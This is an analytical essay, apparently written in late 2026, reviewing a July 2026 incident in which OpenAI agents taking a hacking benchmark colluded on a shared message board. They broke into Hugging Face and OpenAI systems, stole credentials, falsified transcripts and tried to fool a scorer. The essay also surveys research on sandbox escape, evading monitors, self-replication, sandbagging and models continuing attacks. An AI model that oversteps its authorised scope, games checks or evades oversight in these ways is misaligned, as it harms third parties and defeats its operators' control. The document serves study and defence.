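| 27 June | Scanning of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
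| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the store | Staff rebuilt the store, and testing resumed two days later |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The final alert came 68 days after the first note and almost eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out.

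The June entry is the most awkward for OpenAI. Its responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later did not realize that the board existed or understand what it meant. They treated the compromise as a software flaw and fixed it, and the company then gave the same kind of agents the same kind of task.

### What the outside investigators could see

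The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

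Until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They flagged the gap in their draft, and OpenAI collected a much broader set. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and were able to trace 99 of them to the agent behind the message.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators reviewed dates from 7 July or later. This leaves out the training runs in May where the behaviour first appeared, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for a severe loss of control.

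OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

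The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often sided with whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had been deceptive. The number of agents on the board comes from a simple text search, so it is fairly reliable, but claims about why agents acted as they did depend much more on an AI model's judgement.

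METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. Almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, but without its usual filters against hacking.

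Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. Better falsification would be harder to spot, so the true share may be higher.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement about the attack that the models had broken in to get solutions to ExploitGym, but METR investigated and found something odder.

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a test program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI was not running that check, so the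 agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

The agents therefore spent days trying to fool an examiner that did not exist. They tried to replace the test programs with easier ones, doctor their own records, and find out how the scorer worked. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, for example in records of other ExploitGym runs.

METR had its analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were for about 30. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore partly right. METR did not have time to check these labels closely and thinks the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

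OpenAI traces the behaviour to training, where cheating had sometimes been rewarded. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents.

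OpenAI had trained this model to be very persistent and to work with other agents. Some of its training took place while the first message board was up and the route to the internet was open, so the July agents had, in a sense, practised under those conditions.

The test then gave them a reason to use what they had learned. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but they account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The chance that a given task came up on the board was therefore about 47 times higher if it was unsolved:

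(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of these tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the test programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. That is more than the 22% OpenAI's models have never solved, so either the estimate is too high or models sometimes pass by unintended routes. Time mattered as well as difficulty, and agents were more likely to end up on the board the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them to do.

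Agents also took on one another's goals. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it had permission. The safeguards that might have interrupted this were not running, for the reasons OpenAI has given.

### Agents that recognised the line

METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

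Ethical concerns did sometimes change what agents did, usually in small ways. One agent that was already inside Hugging Face's systems held back from rebooting or deleting servers. Another agent proposed on the board that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access. A different agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), and the first dropped the plan, though both were willing to keep using a hacked machine.

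METR describes one agent that refused to take part at all after noticing that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to run malicious code. OpenAI quotes more than one refusal, including one from an agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Neither organisation says how many agents refused. Of the 533 agents that METR tracked from before the attack, at most about 50 did not take part, and some of those may have been busy with other things.

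No agent told a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting it, but none of them tried. One noted that it had no user to notify, which was true of the way OpenAI had set up the test. But although the agents had shown great ingenuity in looking for other things, they did not look for another way to report it.

### Three readings of the same facts

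Some people interpret these events as the work of a misaligned collective, a group of agents pursuing its own aims against its operator's wishes. The strongest evidence for this is how much the agents did for each other. One agent assigned work to others across several projects, and hundreds ended up working on them. It had some agents recruit volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteer's run. When an agent with plenty of budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, others urged it on, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents near the end of their runs passed notes to newer ones. By 13 July, some were signing their messages cryptographically so that no other agent could impersonate them.

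This reading does not easily explain why the agents' aims were so narrow. The agents held credentials for much of another company's internal systems and mostly used them to look for clues about a scorer. They worked hard to deceive that scorer and to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Nor did it find agents disguising their written reasoning, although anyone who read that reasoning would have discovered the scheme. On 19 July, agents had administrator control of an OpenAI cluster and access to hundreds of stored secrets. Their last action in OpenAI's timeline before staff began stopping the runs was to capture a flag.

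For weeks hardly anyone got in the agents' way, so they may have had no need to hide from people. For the same reason, the July intrusion provides little evidence of how such a group would behave once people started to resist it.

A plainer explanation is that the agents took seeking a high score to an extreme. One reader of the essay Cotra published on Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This accounts for the unsolved tasks, the intense focus on the scorer and the flag on 19 July.

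Score-seeking explains the sacrifices less well. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to set up an experiment whose result will arrive after it has shut down, yet several did, and one called this altruistic. Many of the volunteers had already concluded that they had no chance of succeeding themselves, so they gave up little. But that does not explain why agents also shared useful discoveries when doing so did not help with their own tasks. OpenAI thinks the improvised cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together legitimately. If that training taught them to count other agents' success as partly their own, they were seeking scores as a group, which is close to the view that they acted as a collective.

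The refusals are a problem here too, because the agents that refused to join stood to gain the same kind of score as the ones that joined.

The case for an ordinary containment failure is that a company put agents it had trained to hack in a leaky environment, switched off the alarms and ignored the warnings it did get. Plenty of evidence supports this. Agents that were meant to be isolated shared a store and a set of credentials, and staff let a run continue after tracing suspicious activity to it. The attack also declined partly by accident, since OpenAI did not yet know about it when a large share of the agents stopped at once, at around 01:30 on 12 July. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know what it was.

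Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept trying. After OpenAI closed the known routes on 6 July, agents looked for another and found one in less than two days.

OpenAI calls the episode an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. I doubt this combination is rare. Broken tasks are common in large training runs, as OpenAI itself says, and companies want agents that can work for longer. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

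A combination of parts of all three explanations fits best. The agents wanted high scores, they had learned in training to treat other agents' aims as partly their own, and their environment let them act on both. This is less alarming than a group seeking power for its own sake, because the agents' aims stayed tied to a test, but more worrying than a bad sandbox, because the tendencies came from training methods meant to produce useful agents. Researchers could test this explanation by giving similar agents tasks they can solve, or an accepted way to give up, and seeing whether a collective still forms. The 93% figure suggests that in most cases it would not.

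### Where it falls on the scale

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the July intrusion is a deviation. No damage on record comes near the $1.4 billion at which the next grade, bounded loss of control, begins. The agents stole credentials, code and some private data, and forced two companies into expensive clean-ups. Even if all of this cost $100 million, which is a generous assumption, the intrusion would score 54, below the 62 needed for the next grade. A critic could raise the total by adding the research that OpenAI delayed afterwards, but that delay was mainly due to the company's caution, not to damage done by the agents.

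"Deviation" still seems the right grade because recovery, though slow to start, was not especially hard. Once OpenAI's staff decided to stop the runs, they could do so, and OpenAI reports no attempt by the agents to prevent it. The best argument for a higher grade is that the behaviour persisted. Wiping the message board did not end it, and a different model later picked up keys that the earlier agents had left behind. On 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a leftover version of the research model's family. But these delays mostly reflect how long OpenAI took to understand what it was dealing with.

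The grade measures the harm that occurred, not how close the agents came to causing something worse. The harm could have been much greater if the attack had continued for another week with its coordinators still running. It is hard to say how much greater, because the agents were looking for a scorer that was not there.

### Other incidents in 2026

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its agents had used other people's exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

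METR notes that incidents involving other companies' agents have also included improvised message boards. Those incidents, along with the less severe ones at Anthropic, make it harder to attribute the July intrusion to one company's unusual model or to a particularly bad month at that company.

The flood of uploads in May 2026 to RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software packages, is a much weaker example. According to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026), the registry removed more than 500 malicious packages and paused new registrations. A board member of Ruby Central called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" run through newly created accounts. Nothing in that report suggests that AI agents were involved, and a person with a simple script can run many fake accounts. RubyGems announced that it had stopped the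 attack by 13 May, almost two weeks before OpenAI's agents are known to have first reached the internet without permission. The July agents did use a Ruby package in their attack on OpenAI's own store, but that did not involve the public registry. Without better evidence, the RubyGems uploads should not count as a case of lost control over AI.

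## Whether current systems could escape their operators and stay out of reach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents ran commands on other companies' servers without permission, and they still stopped when OpenAI's staff shut down the test runs. Their commands had travelled a long way, but the models producing them never left OpenAI's machines. The word "escape" tends to blur this, because it runs together four abilities:

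- getting outside a boundary, such as a sandbox or a company's network
- staying unnoticed by the people responsible
- keeping a supply of computing power, and of money if the computing power costs any
- surviving an active effort at removal, once people know about the system and want it gone

An agent can be very good at one of these and very bad at another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against treating proof of one step towards a disaster as proof of the whole route, and they ask for a separate explanation of why people's options for recovery would fail. There is a lot of published evidence on getting out, much of it recent, but very little on surviving removal.

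### Getting outside a boundary

Events in July showed that current agents can get out of some sandboxes. Other incidents from 2026 are weaker evidence than they look. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people lump together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and the UK's AI Security Institute had connected one on purpose. An agent with an open connection has not escaped, but what it does next can still be informative. Meta's model went on to exploit a flaw at another company.

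The boundaries an agent can cross depend mainly on its skill at hacking. AI hacking skill jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

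The seven-month figure applies to writing exploits, or turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI is much less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. The maintainers of the software curl got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, though curl is heavily audited and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly.

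An agent moving through a network needs a series of exploits, not just one. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant gains on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview finished one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever finished it. These results come from tests, and some tests are easier than real attacks. For example, ExploitGym, the test that the July agents were taking, switches off standard protections that a real target would have.

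### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the most thorough attempt so far to study what happens after an AI system escapes its operators. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March could start a rogue deployment, and how well one would withstand the company's security. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning they write before acting. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

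METR sorted its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to capability, propensity and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth, or an understanding of what an adversary would do. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies told it about their own use of agents.

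METR reviewed 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, agents giving themselves extra privileges, faked results and attempts to cover tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR used whatever cases it could find in company publications, private reports and its own tests, so the sample can't show how often agents misbehave, though it is more informative about when they do. Faced with a hard task, agents routinely overstepped or deceived to complete it, or to look as if they had. On one programming task that METR had made hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, a figure that 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes.

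METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In 2026, an agent would therefore most likely start a rogue deployment to get more computing power for a difficult task. It is unclear why such an agent would keep the deployment going after the task ended, although the July agents did pass their projects on to newer agents.

Agents often had the same permissions as the employee who launched them, and the company did not monitor some of the cloud jobs they could start. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities as he found them, one within a day, and Rein guessed that another 5 to 20 basic ones remained.

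METR thinks this is less serious than it sounds. Rein could plan in private, whereas the most capable models had to reason in readable text to do anything hard. METR judged that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. Even without that, Rein expected a model that kept taking rogue actions to be caught within a few days, or some weeks at most.

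METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. "Small" means roughly the computing power available to one employee, perhaps enough to run a single copy of a leading model. "Not robust" means that agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

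The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR is frank about what it gave up in return:

- A company could leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not say so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether some other company started and withdrew.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged this only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting detail disappeared without a note.
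- METR held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions. If these concessions biased the report, they probably biased it in the companies' favor. The finding that agents could start a rogue deployment is therefore more reliable than the finding that they could not sustain one.

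METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no repeat seems to have appeared by early December. The closest thing to one is an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. It gives six METR staff roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to a report on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

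Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out that autumn, but neither shows whether an agent could keep a hidden deployment running. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own document, under terms that let Anthropic block publication, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. That review, however, is about the dangers of automating AI research.

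### Staying unnoticed

A rogue deployment needs only a few things to go right at the start, but after that it has to avoid serious mistakes every day. If the chance of discovery is 10% a day, a deployment has a 48% chance of surviving its first week and a 4% chance of surviving 30 days (0.9³⁰). If the daily chance is 1%, it has a 74% chance of surviving 30 days. So a somewhat stealthier agent, or a company that watched somewhat less closely, could make a deployment last months instead of days.

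The length of the tasks agents can complete is a poor guide to whether they could escape their operators and stay out of reach. The models METR examined could do nearly all of its software tasks, including ones that take a professional 10 to 20 hours, and agents can now recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. But in that kind of work, an agent can check its work and try again. An agent in hiding can't undo a clumsy attempt, which may set off an investigation. It must also keep its story consistent across logs, bills and credentials that different people look at.

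METR's most direct test of whether models can judge what would evade monitoring used 32 strategies written by Rein, 16 that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. The best internal Anthropic models did barely better than chance at telling them apart, 80,000 Hours reports. Coming up with a good strategy is presumably harder than recognising one.

In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems "still seem relatively bad" at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the year's incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one case at OpenAI that Rein links to, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person was looking at it three minutes later, though the run went on for another two and a half hours. Rein's assessment is a general impression rather than a measurement,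 and it is subject to a selection problem, because an agent that hid successfully would not be among the incidents anyone could review.

There are signs of agents trying harder to hide. In the AI Security Institute's test, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The Institute had set up no special monitoring for the test and caught the agent through ordinary network monitoring. The July agents continued for weeks though they barely hid from people, so how long an agent stays unnoticed seems to depend at least as much on its operator as on the agent.

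### Computing power and money

An agent inside an AI company can get computing power easily, because it can often use whatever the employee it works for can use. Outside the company, it would have to buy or steal machines.

Agents were bad at earning money in the spring. Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much as it could, and it made nothing in four runs. Many people would also make nothing in four days, so this result is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. An AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. There have been several model releases since both results.

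An AI system could get around this problem by taking over someone else's server. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, with no human help after the first instruction. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Companies do not give outsiders access to the weights of Claude or GPT models (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), so agents running on those models copied the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

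| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy | Runs that ended in refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

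The success rates exclude refusals, which is reasonable for a test of what models can do but makes GPT-5.4 look more successful than it was. It produced a copy in only 15% of all its runs. The servers were also easy to break into, since each had one simple flaw and no further defences. The steep rise within each model family is harder to dismiss, because every model was tested on the same server.

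The models had more trouble making a working copy than breaking in. One open Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs where it did not refuse, and got a working copy running in 19%. A smaller one took control in 36% and never produced a working copy. These results show, on a very small scale, the gap between starting an escape and sustaining it. Opus 4.6 had largely closed that gap on this test by February.

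Air and colleagues also let the copies keep spreading. After a single prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking into each through a different kind of flaw. The researchers had rented and prepared all four machines, and they ended the experiment at that point.

### Surviving removal

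The few times people have set out to remove rogue agents, they have succeeded. Hugging Face and OpenAI both did so in July, though many of the agents attacking Hugging Face had already stopped. OpenAI's earlier rebuild of its software store did not keep agents out for long, apparently because the company thought it was only fixing a software flaw and did not know it was removing agents.

None of those agents seriously fought back, so there is no record of a real contest. A company would still probably win one in its own data centres, because it controls the power, the network and the accounts, and can switch off machines without the agents' cooperation. Its difficulties would be mostly practical, such as finding every copy, undoing whatever the agents had changed or left behind, and perhaps stopping a lot of legitimate work to be sure it had succeeded. A company that relied on agents for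 most of its engineering might hesitate to do that, whereas METR's finding assumes a high-priority effort.

All of this depends on the weights remaining under the developer's control. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required a second person to approve access to model weights, so a rogue agent would have had to persuade or trick somebody. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. If an agent or a thief did get a copy out, the developer could no longer shut it down by stopping its own runs. The developer would need help from the owners of the machines running the copy, which might be in countries unwilling to cooperate.

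If a model's weights are public, an agent doesn't need to steal them to copy the model. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested found that they could download the model again from Hugging Face, and did so instead of transferring it between machines. Even if every infected machine were cleaned, the model could still be downloaded from there. Hugging Face could take the file down, but that wouldn't remove the copies people had already saved.

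Like an epidemic, a population of copies grows if each one, on average, sets up more than one successor before someone removes it. In the Palisade tests, copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of attempts on the third machine in the chain. At that rate, 17 attempts per copy would be enough for growth (17 × 0.06 = 1.02). Real servers are harder to break into. If one attempt in a thousand worked, each copy would need about a thousand attempts, which would create a lot of noisy activity for defenders to notice. Removing copies faster helps even when the agents are good at breaking in, because each copy gets fewer attempts.

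Household devices could also be targets. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A small model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 kinds of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with public weights, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and say models that replicate across such devices may be possible soon afterwards.

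Such a replicator would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to stop because nobody could switch it off from one place. If the number of copies doubled every three days without interference, people would have to keep the average copy's lifetime below 3 / ln 2, or about 4.3 days, to make the number shrink. A company's security team could do this without much difficulty, but it would be hard for millions of people who own a TV box and have never thought about its software.

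The danger is limited at the moment because the models hardest to remove are also the weakest. A model small enough for a TV box cannot do what Claude Mythos 5 can, and a model that can needs specialised hardware, which is less widely owned and more closely watched. A swarm of small replicators might persist indefinitely but do no more damage than an ordinary botnet, which would fall far short of a strict loss of control. But the gap in ability between small and large models is not fixed. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on a single data-centre chip and matched GPT-5.4's 33% in the replication test.

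Public weights also remove one of the reassurances in METR's findings, because a person can deliberately launch a self-replicating model, which then needs no motive of its own. This misuse also becomes a loss of control if the person can't stop the model. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already believe that nobody can keep malicious actors from getting strong hacking abilities.

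### From the spring results to today's models

METR's finding that agents could not sustain a robust rogue deployment was almost nine months old by early December 2026. METR had predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months.

AI systems have become better at hacking. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. From mid-March to early December, the slower rate implies growth by a factor of about 2.1, and the faster rate a factor of about 3.6. METR's results may already reflect some of this growth, since METR tested unreleased models and has not said whether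 Mythos Preview was among them.

But agents fell short in March because they lacked judgement and stealth, not hacking skill, and nobody has published a trend for judgement or stealth. Such abilities can also arrive quickly. Claude models went from 16% on Palisade's replication test in November to 81% with the next release in February. METR's spring result is weak evidence that today's agents cannot sustain a rogue deployment, and no evidence that they can. Cotra's forecast that agents will likely be able to set up a rogue deployment by February 2027 is a judgement about the trend, made after seeing what the July agents did.

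Surviving removal still looks like the weakest of the four abilities for the strongest models, which run only in data centres their developers own or rent. These models have shown they can get out, and they can borrow computing power from the company that runs them and go unnoticed for weeks if nobody is watching. Nobody has yet seen one survive attempts to remove it by people who knew it was there. Hiding from a real investigation is probably the next weakest ability, and it matters more than its rank suggests because a company won't try to remove a deployment it doesn't know about.

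Small models with public weights can do most of the steps of replication but tend to make mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. This unreliability offers some protection, but Zhou and Freeman's projection suggests the protection may not last far into 2027.

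## Whether current systems would act against their operators

An agent's abilities endanger its operators only if it uses those abilities against their wishes. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that could explain how to make a bioweapon but always refuses.

Testers have to infer a model's capability and propensity from its behavior. A capability test works only if the model tries, so a model that deliberately holds back, which researchers call sandbagging, looks incapable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning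 that it needed to underperform.

The opposite mistake is to take a lack of skill for good behaviour. In July 2026, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software maintainer. To find out how common this was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target, and each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge.

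| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver the attack | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
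| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to. It might have attacked if it had been more skilled or had found an easier route.

OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may be part of the reason. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% of runs for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell sharply in later releases. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), yet it attacked in 0.3% of runs. A more capable model may therefore attack more or less often, so testers have to measure how often it attacks separately from its capability.

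### Starting an attack and carrying on with one

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident. On a long task, an agent accumulates more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let several models continue with simulated tools.

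Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 such edits. All six other models compared except Opus 5.5 also frequently continued it.

Those five include Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which hardly ever delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios. A model that is very unlikely to begin an attack can apparently still be quite likely to finish one that is under way. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the starting point may not fully explain the difference in results.

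AISI tests whether models sabotage safety research. One test looks for sabotage that nobody prompted. Another begins after the model's earlier reasoning and actions have already started an attempt, and measures whether the model continues it. The second situation could be common in real work, because agents routinely pick up tasks from summaries and from one another's notes.

How often a model acts against its operators depends on what has already happened in the run, and on how hard the task is, as METR also found in its 44 incidents. A single number therefore can't describe a model's propensity to do so.

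### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to measure propensity is to describe a situation and ask the model how it would behave. Some of these questionnaires are very crude. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, writing in March 2026, argue that such questionnaires rest on two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers carry over to an agent built on that model, with tools, memory and other supporting software. The second is that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to the next. They mostly dispute the first, because an agent receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire, can take different actions, interacts with an environment that responds, and processes information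 differently.

In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that it is about to be replaced and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent in that position might instead receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about the next day's upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement, and nobody would mention that it could copy itself.

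They call their case preliminary and say the question is still open. The July replay has since given it strong support. Järviniemi and colleagues let the models continue and also asked them directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the limits of the task, but its rate of attacking did not change. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

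The size of that gap depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

A questionnaire does test whether a model can recognise a harmful act. But that is a capability, and Mythos 5 had it.

### Putting agents under pressure

A better method is to give an agent tools and a reason to misuse them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed so that skill hardly matters. In each task, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. It is told that either would do the job and explicitly warned what the harmful one would do. The safe tool then returns error messages, and the researchers add pressure in steps, for example by tightening a deadline, cutting resources or threatening the agent's survival.

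PropensityBench pairs each of 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The tasks cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model copies or deploys itself without human oversight. All the dangerous tools are simulated, so a model can choose an action that it could not carry out unaided.

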